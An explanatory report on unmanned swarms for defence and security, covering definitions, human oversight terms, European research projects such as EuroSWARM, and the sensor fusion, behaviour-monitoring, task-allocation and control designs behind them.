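# Unmanned Swarms for Defence and Security: Command, Sensing and Human Oversight

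## What is an unmanned swarm, and what is it for?

An unmanned swarm is a group of vehicles that have nobody aboard and coordinate with one another, so that a person commands the group rather than each vehicle. The vehicles may be aircraft, ground robots, boats or submersibles. Armed forces want swarms to search and watch large areas, protect bases and convoys, carry supplies and attack targets. Police and border agencies have joined research on using them for surveillance.

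The idea of a robot swarm comes from both animals and military tactics. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that a single ant is simple and almost blind, yet a colony builds, forages and carries off large prey. Typically no leader directs the colony. In the older military sense, swarming means that several units converge on a target from different sides, as horse archers did in the fourth century. Robot swarms borrow from both, but people design them and give them their tasks.

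### Telling a swarm from other groups

There is no generally agreed definition of an unmanned swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli used a loose one: robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a shared goal. They added five features to look for, which were the number of robots, variety among them, collaborative behaviour, communication within the group, and some autonomy and decentralisation. They found little consensus on the number required, with some experts accepting two robots and others requiring at least forty.

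Coordination lets the vehicles in a swarm share out the work of one that drops out. In a fleet where each aircraft has its own pilot or crew, somebody has to notice the gap and send another crew to fill it. In a pre-programmed light show, the gap stays because every drone follows a path computed beforehand. A salvo is a large number of missiles or drones launched together, and if one fails, the rest fly on to their own targets.

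Sources differ on whether a centrally controlled drone display counts as a swarm. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation, all commanded by an external computer. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that such displays count as swarming, though they allow that drones which avoid each other have some limited awareness of their neighbours. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers groups of three to thousands of drones and lists pre-programmed flight paths among the ways to control a swarm. That description would include the Intel display but exclude a pair of cooperating robots.

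Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, thinks the word "swarm" overstates what present machines can do. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, which Tollast wrote for RUSI in July 2026, proposes calling current technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform", because it consists of software, firmware and hardware that let one person run several vehicles. Tollast distinguishes this from groups that react to new situations by their own collective intelligence, and sees no use of such groups on any meaningful scale in Ukraine.

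He worries that buyers who hold out for the full version will miss what they could have now. One operator with a planning app can route tens of long-range drones at once, and it is not hard to give the drones in a salvo some ability to re-route or turn back when they meet electronic jamming. The newest American programme fits his label closely. On 19 November 2026 the US Department of War (a secondary name for the Department of Defense since 2025) announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software through which a single operator directs a mixed fleet on land, at sea and in the air. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes a programme to connect existing vehicles.

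*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) collects stricter definitions common among roboticists, which tend to require three or more robots, little or no central control, and group behaviour that emerges from local interactions. Emergent behaviour results from the local rules the robots follow but isn't specified in any of them. Each robot must sense its surroundings and choose its own next action, with no ground computer holding the plan. The paper objects that looser definitions would count a basketball team as a swarm.

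A strict definition of a swarm has drawbacks, though. According to *Facultative Swarming* (2026), central planning gives efficient coordination that engineers can verify, but it breaks down when communication channels clog or fail. A pure swarm copes better with those failures but gives up the best overall plan and the formal guarantees that certifiers want. The paper's subtitle, "a capability, not a category", suggests that swarming is something a group of robots can do when conditions call for it. *Towards applied swarm robotics* goes further and argues that a narrow definition has restricted the field's applications. The broad sense is more useful for questions of command and oversight, because somebody who has to answer for twenty vehicles needs to know what they are doing whether a ground station or the vehicles themselves divided up the work.

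### Mixed swarms

A heterogeneous swarm is one whose members differ in vehicle type, sensors or payload. Aircraft of the same type can form one if some carry infrared cameras and others carry radio receivers.

Suppose a unit has to watch a wooded valley at night. It scatters small ground sensors that pick up vibration and sound. These last a long time on a battery, but they are poor at telling a patrol from a herd of deer. When one raises an alarm, a small aircraft flies over with a thermal camera. The aircraft can identify what it sees, but it must soon return to recharge, so a ground vehicle drives up, parks where it has a view, and stays. Each machine makes up for a weakness in another. If the software works, the operator gets one report of the event instead of the three that separate systems would have produced.

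That last condition is demanding. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that mixed swarms are said to be harder to build than uniform ones, and the vehicles in the example differ in speed, endurance and what they can perceive. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* proposes treating a mixed group as several swarms working together rather than as a single swarm. Military planners have mostly ignored this distinction. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned in its OFFSET programme to combine aircraft and ground robots for missions in cities, and developers of the European border-surveillance project ROBORDER combined aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submersibles.

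### Command, control and the loop

Command and control means the people, software and links used to task, monitor, correct and stop a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish command, which is deciding what should happen, from control, which is making it happen by passing on orders, organising their execution, checking the result and reporting it to whoever commands. In the valley, "watch this area until dawn and tell me about people on foot" is a command, while choosing which aircraft responds to an alarm, and by what route, is control.

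One person can steer a single vehicle, but as numbers grow, nobody can steer every member, so human control has to shift to the group as a whole. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that a swarm, once launched, could be said to exercise tactical control over its own members, meaning the detailed local direction of movement that a junior commander would otherwise handle. People higher in the chain of command make the larger decisions beforehand, such as whether to send a swarm and under what restrictions. All of this depends on communications, which an enemy can jam and water or terrain can block.

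With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can stop it. Both terms can describe a sensing swarm, where an aircraft might need the operator's permission to investigate an alarm, or might take off unless the operator objects.

The phrases matter most for weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy counts a weapon as "in the loop" if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some guided missiles that find their own way after launch qualify because a person chose the target, even if that person cannot call the missile back. A weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated is "out of the loop".

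### What armed forces hope to gain

The most obvious attraction of a sensing swarm is wide coverage. ALTISS, a European project for long-endurance surveillance aircraft, finished in December 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU-funded drone swarms promise faster threat detection* (2026) describes the method. A receiver detects a radio signal and estimates where it came from, software turns cameras towards the spot, and image analysis refines the location and identifies what is there. One operator oversees the group. ASSETs+'s *Highly Automated Swarm of Affordable ISR Long Endurance UAVs for force protection* puts the funding at €3.2 million, which is small for military aviation.

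Redundancy was central to SABUVIS II, a project on underwater vehicles that Poland led with Germany, Portugal and Slovenia. It ran for four years, cost €3.7 million and ended in February 2026. Satellite positioning does not work under water and messages travel slowly, so a distant operator can't rescue a vehicle in difficulty. The European Defence Agency's *EDA project develops technology for underwater drones to move in swarms* (2026) reports that mixed swarms were demonstrated in the field in three countries, and that when one unit fails the others compensate. Mixing vehicle types limits this, because if only one vehicle carries the right sensor, the others can take over its route but can't do its sensing.

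Sweden's swarm shows the appeal of cheap vehicles and few operators. In January 2025 the defence minister, Pål Jonson, presented a system whose command software the aerospace company Saab had helped design. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters sending back footage from above snowy forest. The drones can carry different sensors and payloads, and one operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms from a mobile phone. *Sweden to field fast-tracked 'swarming drone' capability, says defence minister* (Jennings) reports Jonson saying that a single soldier could control up to 100 drones. The army first showed the technology publicly that spring at the exercise Arctic Strike 25, according to Nordic Defence Sector, which repeats the figure of 100 but does not say how many drones flew.

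Small drones are cheap partly because they can't operate for long. Gosselin-Malo gives a typical flight time of around 30 minutes. The Kyiv Post quotes Jonson as saying that the drones get around this by dividing the tasks, going home to recharge and then returning. Watching one place continuously therefore takes more drones than are ever in the air at once, so the price of one quadcopter is a poor guide to the price of a night's surveillance. Jonson added that software changes could rapidly turn the same machines into attack drones.

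Claims about savings in personnel also need care, because a swarm could sharply cut the number of operators and still need most of the people who support them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping one uncrewed Predator aircraft in the air for 24 hours could take up to 168 people, so it is easy to see why people hope that one person could run many vehicles. But Tollast notes in a RUSI article that each Ukrainian drone operator relies on drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly.

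The remaining aim is to expose fewer soldiers to danger. ARTUS, a €1.5 million project that ran from February 2021 to January 2023, built robots to carry loads and observe for infantry platoons in rough terrain. An operator sets a path or a pattern of collective movement, and the vehicles avoid obstacles and each other. The group can continue if one vehicle loses its communications or its ability to move, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA-managed project develops demonstrator for intelligent swarm of robots* (2023). The demonstrator had two robots, so if one failed, the other would continue alone. Two is also below GAO's minimum of three for a swarm.

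All this follows more than a decade of European spending. Maaike Verbruggen, in *Supplementary documentation to European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Paper no. 65*, listed seventeen EU-funded or EU-coordinated efforts in 2019, the earliest from 2007. A selection, with the dates as they then stood:

| Effort | Years | What it set out to develop |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMUT | 2015–17 | Ways to reduce operators' workload during surveillance by aircraft swarms |
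| SWARMs | 2015–18 | Cooperating underwater robots, mostly for civilian use |
| SABUVIS | from 2015 | Underwater surveillance vehicles modelled on animals |
| EuroSWARM | 2016–17 | Command and control for a mixed swarm of sensors |
| ROBORDER | 2017–21 | A mixed swarm for border surveillance |
| OCEAN2020 | 2018–21 | Air, surface and underwater vehicles linked to crewed naval units |
| Airborne electronic attack | from 2019 | Among other things, control of electronic attacks by drone swarms |

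Surveillance is the most common purpose on the list. Verbruggen warns against treating the list as representative, since military secrecy hides some projects. She could not determine whether two of the seventeen involved a swarm or just a team of robots.

### From a laboratory room to Perdix

In 2006 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology flew three to five quadrotors at a time, each a little smaller than a seagull, in a room with furniture as obstacles. An indoor positioning system tracked the aircraft, each was networked with a PC, and one operator with no piloting skills could command them all. MIT News' *MIT's intelligent aircraft fly, cooperate autonomously* describes tests in which the team changed the mission midway or removed an aircraft. Jonathan How, who led the work, explained its purpose: "You don't want 40 people on the ground operating 10 vehicles." Tollast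 adds that such experiments took weeks to plan and that the aircraft could not process much data on board.

The numbers had grown tenfold by August 2015, when the US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 aircraft together. Tollast describes this as 50 drones under one ground control station. The school's own report, *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (Hunsaker, 2015), states that two operators managed the aircraft, which flew in two groups of 25. This matters for claims about one-person control. The aircraft cooperated in a basic way, with followers keeping to a leader and exchanging information over wireless links.

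In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones over China Lake, California, according to the Department of Defense. (Tollast gives 100 drones and one aircraft.) The drones survived ejection at six-tenths of the speed of sound, then demonstrated collective decision-making and formation flying. Tollast attributes this to better onboard chips. William Roper, who ran the office behind the test, said the drones were not following a script and the swarm had no leader. If so, Perdix would be closer to the roboticists' strict definition of a swarm than most of what followed. The department also promised that humans would always be in the loop of its future battle network, but did not explain in its announcement how a person would approve decisions that 103 aircraft were making together.

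## How does a swarm of different sensors watch an area?

EuroSWARM, a small European research project that ended in early 2018, is a good example to follow from end to end because its developers published how most parts of the system work. It came out of a pilot project in which the EU tested paying for defence research from its common budget. In its *Call for Proposals for the Pilot Project on defence research* (2016), the European Defence Agency asked for a live experiment in which a mixed swarm of sensors performed typical military tasks. The agency ruled out "purely offensive tasks" but allowed a swarm to propose potential targets and to include jammers, lasers and smoke generators for protection.

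Cranfield University in Britain led the EuroSWARM project, with the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) and the University of Patras in Greece. The European Defence Agency's project sheet, *Unmanned Heterogeneous Swarm of Sensor Platforms (EuroSWARM)*, lists an EU contribution of €434,000 and a planned length of twelve months. The fullest technical account is *Autonomous Unmanned Heterogeneous Vehicles for Persistent Monitoring* by Lappas, Shin and colleagues (2022).

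### The camp and its ground sensors

The EuroSWARM project's website, *Unmanned Heterogeneous Swarm of Sensor Platforms*, describes a camp that holds fuel and ammunition in rough, partly hilly country. The scenario resembles the wooded valley described earlier, but skirmishes are frequent, sabotage is likely, and the soldiers must avoid escalating the conflict. Guards take turns watching the perimeter. Because hills block the view from any central point, they rely on ground sensors scattered over a large area around the camp.

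As in the valley, the ground sensors raise the alarm and the drones identify its cause, in this case by sending live video to a guard. The drones that EuroSWARM used could operate for only about 30 minutes, so they stay on the ground until they are needed for an alarm or some other special task.

Lappas and colleagues list the design of the static sensor network among the key technologies but do not explain a method for deciding where the sensors should go. In their simulations, four sensors with a range of 10 metres sit in the middle, with overlapping coverage, around whatever needs protecting. Four more with a range of 5 metres and twelve with a range of 1.5 metres form an "early warning frontier". The overlap in the middle means that one failure there leaves a smaller gap, but each sensor adds less coverage. The distances are those of a scale model, and the layout was an input to the simulation,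 so it can't show that their placement method works.

### From detections to a track

Data fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. Suppose a camera on one aircraft detects a person. The picture gives only a direction, so the person could be anywhere along a line from the camera. A camera on another aircraft gives a different line, and the person is where the two cross. The calculation only works if the software knows where each aircraft is and which way its camera points. At a horizontal distance of 30 metres, a compass error of 4° shifts the line by about two metres.

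In EuroSWARM, software attached to each sensor detected the target and sent its coordinates to a local computer. The computer kept a running estimate of the target's position using an extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking method. The filter predicts the target's next position from its recent movement, then averages the prediction with the new detections, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error.

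Lappas and colleagues simulated three airborne cameras, 25 to 30 metres up, watching one target that moved at 3 to 8 km/h and sometimes stood still. They added slowly varying errors to the aircraft's positions and headings. They gave heading the larger share of the angular error because power lines and lumps of iron can disturb a magnetic compass. In one run with a typical heading error of 4°, the target's estimated position was off by 1.2 metres on average and occasionally by more than 5 metres.

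The researchers then added collaborative positioning, which uses the swarm's shared observations to correct the aircraft's own navigation errors. Software can distinguish a compass error from the motion of the aircraft and the target because the error drifts slowly while they keep moving. The average error in the run fell to 0.5 metres. Over many runs without the correction, the system could keep the average error below one metre only if heading errors stayed under 4.5° and position errors under 0.4 metres. Correcting headings made tracking almost 50% less sensitive to heading errors, but it could also make tracking more sensitive to position errors. Keeping position errors under 0.4 metres is difficult for a small, cheap aircraft, so the correction could worsen tracking on the very aircraft that need it.

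The simulation left out much of what makes fusion hard. There was only one target, so the software never had to work out whether two cameras had detected the same person or two different people, and nothing blocked the view. All three sensors were airborne cameras, so the test was about combining viewpoints. It did not address how much weight to give a ground sensor's alarm when a camera finds nothing there, a problem that a camp with a mixed swarm would face every night.

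### Scoring behaviour

A track shows where a car has been, but a guard also needs to know whether its movements are odd. Because nobody can study dozens of tracks at once, EuroSWARM's behaviour monitor converts each track into a string of characters and looks up the string in a dictionary of patterns.

An earlier Cranfield system, described by Oh, Shin and colleagues in *Fuzzy Expert Rule-Based Airborne Monitoring of Ground Vehicle Behaviour*, codes each kind of vehicle movement as a digit. Moving at less than 1 metre per second is 0. Left and right turns are 1 and 8, and left and right lane changes are 2 and 7. Slowing down is 4 and speeding up is 5, while widening or closing the gap to the vehicle in front is 3 or 6. The system adds a digit every half second, so "440000" describes a car that slows down for about a second and then stands still for two.

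Lappas and colleagues used regular expressions, which are search patterns with compulsory and optional parts, because exact strings would miss too much. A car that takes half a second longer to brake, for example, produces "444000". One pattern might match any string of 4s followed by at least three 0s. Shin, Turchi and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior monitoring using learning techniques and regular-expressions-based pattern matching*, had developed the technique for vehicles on multi-lane roads. It can search for predefined manoeuvres and also flag unusual movements.

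To build its dictionary, the EuroSWARM team first trained a neural network on 20,000 strings, three quarters of them normal, to score any string from 0 (abnormal) to 1 (normal). It then ran another 20,000 strings through the network, sorted them into bins by score, and generated regular expressions to describe each bin. To judge a new car, the software searches the bins for a match, starting with the most normal. Most cars behave normally, so most searches end early, and the dictionary took about half as long as the network to run.

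The dictionary is also easier to change than a neural network. Slowing down and stopping is ordinary in town traffic but could be suspicious beside a military base. To adapt the dictionary to the new setting, somebody can move that pattern to another bin, whereas they would have to retrain a neural network.

On 2,000 random test strings, the dictionary's scores agreed with the network's about 85% of the time, where Lappas and colleagues counted any difference within a 20% error threshold as agreement. This figure measures how faithfully the dictionary copies the network, not how often either is right about a real driver. The network had learned from invented data. The researchers generated normal strings with a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends on the one before, and made abnormal ones by inserting a known suspicious sequence into random digits.

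They also simulated two cars near a base surrounded by roads. One drove past and left, and its score stayed close to 1. The other loitered on the four roads around the base, then slowed and stopped at 145 seconds, when its score fell close to 0. The system detected the second car, but it did so from the same "slow down and stop" manoeuvre that the researchers had used to illustrate suspicious behaviour. A driver with a flat tyre would produce the same string. Two cars are also far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, which matters because false alarms would wear the guards out.

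Oh and colleagues had tried to reduce false alarms by adding context. Their system combined the digit string with the car's speed, its location and the state of the traffic, using 36 rules to choose among four levels of alert: allow, monitor, investigate and respond. An ordinary car moving slowly on a general road gets "allow". On a road next to a protected site, the same car gets "investigate", or "monitor" if traffic is congested. The traffic setting lets a person tell the software about local conditions. EuroSWARM's dictionary is quicker to adapt, but the account of it mentions no equivalent setting.

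Two months after EuroSWARM's outdoor trial, an official at the European Defence Agency was still cautious about behaviour monitoring. In *EDA swarmed sensor project points to larger technology* (2018), Jane's reported the official as saying that it "requires enormous computational complexity" and that sensor networks could not yet manage it without help from a control centre. Lappas and colleagues, however, claimed that their algorithms needed little computing power. Both could be true if matching a string to a dictionary takes little computation but producing reliable tracks from several cameras takes a lot. Either way, a score that sends a drone for a closer look carries less risk than one that informs a decision to attack.

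### Deciding which vehicle watches what

Once the system has several targets, it must assign a vehicle to watch each one, which is called task allocation. If exactly one aircraft watches each target, two aircraft and five targets allow 2⁵ = 32 allocations, and a computer can check them all. Ten aircraft and twenty targets allow 10²⁰, too many to check when a decision is needed within seconds. EuroSWARM therefore looked for a good allocation without trying every one.

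The shortcut relies on *submodularity*, a mathematical form of diminishing returns. The first camera pointed at a person adds a great deal of information, the second adds less, and the tenth adds almost nothing. In symbols, let f(A) be the value of a set A, let B be a larger set that contains all of A, and let u be something that is in neither. The function f is submodular if, for every such choice,

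f(A ∪ {u}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {u}) − f(B).

The left side is what u adds to the small set, and the right side is what it adds to the large one. In a surveillance example from *Sample Greedy Based Task Allocation for Multiple Robot Systems* (Shin, Li and Segui-Gasco, 2019), the more places a robot already has to monitor, the less time it can spend on an extra one.

EuroSWARM's measure of value, its reward function, has two parts. The first rewards a good match between sensor and target. Lappas and colleagues describe each target's visibility by a bell curve with mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ², and each sensor's characteristics by another with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². They measure how far apart the curves are with the Bhattacharyya distance Δ, whose standard form is

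Δ = (μⱼ − μᵢ)² / 4(σⱼ² + σᵢ²) + ½ ln[(σⱼ² + σᵢ²) / 2σⱼσᵢ].

Identical curves have a distance of 0. The match score is ω = exp(−Δ²/2σ²), where σ is a setting that controls how quickly the score falls as the curves move apart. A perfect match scores 1. For a set of targets A given to one aircraft, the first part of the reward is

f₁(A) = min{M(A), δM(T)},

where M(A) is the total match score for A, T is the set of all targets, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that can cap the reward.

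The other part discourages giving everything to one aircraft. If an aircraft has |A| of the |T| targets, then

f₂(A) = (1 − 1/|T|) + (1 − 2/|T|) + … + (1 − |A|/|T|).

With five targets, an aircraft's first target adds 0.8, its second 0.6, and its fifth nothing. The aircraft's full reward is α₁f₁(A) + α₂f₂(A), where the user picks the weights α₁ and α₂. The swarm's reward is the sum over all aircraft.

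The *greedy algorithm* builds an allocation one step at a time. It calculates how much reward each possible pairing of an unassigned target with an aircraft would add, makes the best pairing permanent, and repeats until no targets are left. In the paper's example, three enemy soldiers and two enemy vehicles approach the camp. One aircraft has an infrared camera and the other an optical one. The researchers set both weights to 0.5, gave the infrared camera the same bell curve as the soldiers, and gave the optical camera the same one as the vehicles. With no cap on the reward (δ = 1), the steps work out as follows:

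| Step | Target | Aircraft | Reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First soldier | Infrared | 0.9 |
| 2 | First vehicle | Optical | 0.9 |
| 3 | Second soldier | Infrared | 0.8 |
| 4 | Second vehicle | Optical | 0.8 |
| 5 | Third soldier | Infrared | 0.7 |

The total is 4.1, which matches the published result. The last column shows the diminishing returns, with each extra soldier worth 0.1 less to the infrared aircraft. Swapping the cameras' targets would give only about 2.7, and assigning all five targets to the infrared aircraft would give about 3.0.

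The *greedily excluding algorithm*, which the team developed to save computing time, starts by giving every target to every aircraft. Each aircraft then repeatedly drops the target whose removal reduces its reward the least, until each target belongs to one aircraft. If every aircraft drops the same target, the algorithm gives it back to the one that gains the most from it. Here the infrared aircraft drops vehicles first and the optical aircraft drops soldiers first, so they end up with the same allocation as before.

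The ordinary greedy algorithm needed 60 reward calculations. It considers 10 pairings at the first step, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, which makes 30, and each takes two calculations, one with the target and one without. The excluding version needed 36, a saving of 40%. Lappas and colleagues also list 243 for an exhaustive search. This is 3⁵, which would fit if each target could go to either aircraft or to neither, but there are only 32 allocations that assign every target. Checking all 32 would take about as much work as the greedy algorithm, so an example this small can't show much advantage over exhaustive search. The advantage comes with scale, since for ten aircraft and twenty targets the greedy algorithm would consider 2,100 pairings instead of 10²⁰ allocations.

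The greedy algorithm always achieves at least half the best possible reward if the reward is submodular and an extra task never lowers it. Shin and colleagues trace that result to a proof from the late 1970s. In the camp example, the greedy algorithm found the best allocation. The proof doesn't cover the excluding version, for which the EuroSWARM team relied on simulations.

A larger worry is that the reward may not measure the right thing. The researchers built the correct answer into the camp example by giving each camera the same curve as its intended targets, but real vehicles have hot engines, which an infrared camera can detect well. The reward also does not account for distance or battery charge, so an aircraft on the far side of the camp scores as highly as one overhead. An extra target never lowers an aircraft's score, although Shin and colleagues point out that a robot with too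 many targets may spend its time travelling between them and learn little about any. They propose a method that considers a random sample of the tasks and still guarantees, on average, a quarter of the best reward in such cases.

Newer methods deal with some of these gaps. *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that recalculates the allocation at regular intervals as vehicles join or leave and tasks appear or finish. Before choosing, it removes any pairing of vehicle and task that would take more energy than the vehicle has left. Each vehicle does one task at a time, but several can share a task, which suits a tracking system that needs more than one viewpoint. The vehicles bid for tasks using only what they learn from their neighbours, so they do not need a central computer. Outdated information can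 weaken the guarantee of half the best reward, but the paper derives a limit on how much. In simulated observation missions, the results came close to those of a centralised method, but the algorithm has not been tested in flight.

### Steering, and covering for failed sensors

Once allocation has given a vehicle a destination, guidance software has to get it there. EuroSWARM used *model predictive control* for this. At each step, the vehicle's software predicts where each manoeuvre on a fixed list would lead over the next 21 steps. It discards those that would break the vehicle's limits and picks the one with the best score from the rest. The vehicle carries out only the first step of that manoeuvre, sends its predicted path to the others, and repeats the calculation. Because the list has a fixed length, the calculation always takes about the same time, which matters on a small onboard computer.

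The method adds four penalties, for distance from the assigned point, failure to cover new ground, closeness to other vehicles, and energy use. In simulations by Lappas and colleagues, avoiding collisions had a weight of 10 and covering new ground a weight of 2. Vehicles began to react to each other at 9 metres and were supposed to stay at least 3 metres apart. The method penalises closer spacing but does not forbid it, so collisions are still possible.

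The reward for new coverage also lets the swarm make up for broken sensors. Each vehicle keeps a copy of a map divided into squares 2.5 metres wide. Each square has a number from 0 (not observed during a set period) to 1 (fully observed). Ground within range of a working fixed sensor counts as covered, so vehicles earn no reward for going there. When a fixed sensor fails, the software resets its patch of the map to "not covered". Vehicles can then earn a reward for flying over that patch, so those nearby bend their paths towards it without being ordered to.

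The team tested this with five simulated vehicles. In one run, two of the long-range sensors in the middle and one short-range sensor failed during the mission. In another, a medium-range and a short-range sensor failed. In both runs, vehicles changed course to collect information from the gaps, but only in passing, while staying near their assigned targets. To watch a gap continuously, the system would have to make it a target and send a vehicle to circle there, which would leave one fewer to check alarms.

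The swarm can fill a gap only if a person or the system notices that a sensor has failed. If an intruder covers a sensor and it keeps reporting that it is healthy, the map will still show its area as watched, and the mechanism that normally sends vehicles to fill gaps will tend to steer them away from this one.

The parts also distribute vehicles differently. The published allocation method assigns each target to one aircraft, but an aircraft may receive several targets. The guidance simulation gave each vehicle one destination and sent pairs of vehicles to the same place, while the fusion simulation put three aircraft over a single target. Each part worked in its own simulation, but testing how well one part's output suits the next was left to the field test.

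### The outdoor test

The main outdoor demonstration took place at Cranfield's airport on 8 February 2018, in a space 100 metres square and 30 metres high. The six members of the swarm were three Bebop quadrotors, a larger Erle-Copter quadrotor, a small fixed-wing Disco aircraft that observed from above, and a ground rover. Two of the seven targets were moving rovers, and the other five were stationary. All the vehicles were off-the-shelf models.

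The published totals vary, partly because they mix swarm members with targets. Lappas and colleagues count eight vehicles in the demonstration, which is right if the two target rovers are included. Elsewhere they give "7–10" and, in their conclusion, a swarm of ten. The one trial whose paths they plot took place a day later, with four swarm members and three moving targets. Shin, Tsourdos and colleagues give the same mixture of numbers in *Autonomous Unmanned Heterogeneous Vehicles for Persistent Monitoring*, the 2019 conference version of the same work. One of that paper's authors worked for the European Defence Agency, which managed the grant, so the evidence comes from the people who built the system and the body that oversaw it.

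In the plotted trial, the probability that the mixed swarm had detected every target reached 1. This is encouraging, but the targets were easy to detect because they shared their navigation data over the swarm's network, which an intruder would not do. The paper does not make clear how much of the detection depended on cameras alone. The researchers had also aimed to monitor an area 500 metres on each side with five aircraft and two ground vehicles, but the test area was one twenty-fifth of that size.

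According to the European Defence Agency, the live demonstrations covered task allocation, sensor fusion, tracking and behaviour monitoring. The agency lists the design of the fixed sensor network only among the things shown in simulation. The EuroSWARM website reports that batteries ran down quickly, noise from cheap sensors spread into every later calculation, and in severe weather the small vehicles "start to break down and die". The website rates the level of autonomy as medium.

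In the published trials, nobody jammed the radio links or tried to deceive the sensors, although the scenario assumes a competent enemy who would do both. The trials also did not include crowds, ordinary traffic or animals setting off alarms. None measured whether the guards the system is meant to help understood the alerts, trusted the right ones, or made better decisions than with a plain video feed. EuroSWARM showed that its main parts could run together on cheap vehicles for the length of a demonstration. That was a reasonable result for an early-stage project costing less than half a million euros, but the system is still a long way from being able to guard a camp.

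### Sensing swarms since EuroSWARM

Britain moved to larger swarms and more onboard processing. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, ran a programme called "Many Drones Make Light Work". Its final demonstration, in January 2021, flew 20 fixed-wing drones of five types and sizes (Jennings, 2021). Airforce Technology's *UK flies 20 drone swarm in major test* reports that the drones flew beyond the operators' line of sight, and that several of them analysed sensor data on board and sent only the relevant information to the ground. This reduced the burden on operators and began to answer the complaint that sensor networks could not do their own analysis.

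In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States held a trial at Upavon in Wiltshire under AUKUS, their security partnership. Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* (2023) reports that the three countries' systems operated together as a swarm for the first time, and detected and tracked military targets. According to Janes, the trial used real armoured vehicles, including a Challenger 2 tank and a Warrior, along with an unmanned ground vehicle and two types of unmanned aircraft. The teams also developed machine-learning models together. The setting was much harder than an airfield with seven cooperative targets, and real tanks are a better test of recognition than small rovers.

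ALTISS, the European surveillance project described earlier, also used one sensor to direct another. Its long-endurance aircraft have less need to work in shifts than EuroSWARM's drones, which can stay airborne for 30 minutes.

Sensing has become more closely linked to attack. Janes reports that in February and March 2024 the AUKUS countries flew several unmanned systems in shared airspace during a US Army exercise, and their specialists retrained and integrated the AI on them. The countries aimed to identify and disable ground targets faster.

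## Where in the swarm are decisions made?

EuroSWARM's task-allocation method compares possible pairings of vehicle and target, but a designer still has to choose which computers make the comparison. One vehicle could decide for the whole swarm, a few could share the job, or each could decide for itself. The choice affects what happens when a vehicle crashes, how predictable the swarm is, and which machine an operator has to reach to change the swarm's behaviour.

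### Four designs

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four designs for controlling a swarm, from the most centralised to the least. In centralised control, the members report to one planner, which assigns each of them its tasks. In hierarchical control, squad leaders direct small groups and take orders from leaders above them. In coordination by consensus, the members exchange messages and settle on a plan by vote or auction. In emergent coordination, each member reacts to the others, like a bird in a flock.

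Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish who receives the operator's command from how the members then coordinate, whereas Scharre's list combines the two. The command can go to a central controller or to several squad leaders. In *ensemble-level control*, the operator instead broadcasts a goal to the whole swarm and the members work out how to meet it. In *behavioural control*, every member carries a library of programmed behaviours and the operator picks one. The members can then coordinate by consensus, by emergence, by following a leader, or by choosing whichever action scores highest on a shared measure of value. In theory, any of these methods can be combined with any way of receiving commands.

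This is the more accurate scheme, because real swarms mix methods. One might share data by consensus but follow a leader along its route. Scharre's list is handier for working out what breaks:

| Design | What fails first | How predictable it is | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central node | The node or the links to it | High, since the same inputs can produce the same plan | At the node, before or after it issues a plan |
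| Hierarchy of group leaders | A leader, which strands its group | Fairly high, though leaders may adapt orders locally | At the top, or at one group's leader |
| Negotiation or auction | The exchange of messages, so members act on different information | Moderate, since the result depends on which messages arrive | On the goal, the scoring rule, or a plan that waits for approval |
| Local rules | The group's behaviour, when conditions differ from those in testing | Low in detail | On rules, goals and boundaries, mostly beforehand |

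*A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) gives an example of a central node. An infantry platoon has cleared a building and wants to move on without leaving soldiers to guard it, so it leaves three to five small robots and five to ten fixed sensors. A "chief robot" takes the mission from a soldier, divides it into tasks such as patrolling the second floor, assigns them, collects reports and revises the plan, so the soldier, who may still be fighting, only has to instruct one machine.

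If the chief robot breaks down, the others cannot revise the plan unless one of them takes over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention simple rules of succession, such as passing control to the robot with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. Only a robot with the necessary abilities can take over, and a mixed swarm may have few of those. A fixed microphone could not replace the chief robot in Young and Kott's building, for example. A swarm can also end up with two leaders if the old leader is working normally but loses contact with some members, who then appoint a successor.

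A hierarchy reduces the traffic through any one node and lets a group react without waiting for orders from the top. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest it for swarms too large for a single controller, but they also cite an expert who thinks it works best in small groups, because orders take longer to reach everyone as numbers grow. The number of steps need not grow much. If each leader directs ten machines, an order from the operator reaches 100 robots through one layer of leaders and 1,000 through two. The delay becomes serious if all the radios have to take turns on one channel. A leader's failure can also do more damage in the larger swarm, where losing one at the top level would strand 100 robots at the bottom.

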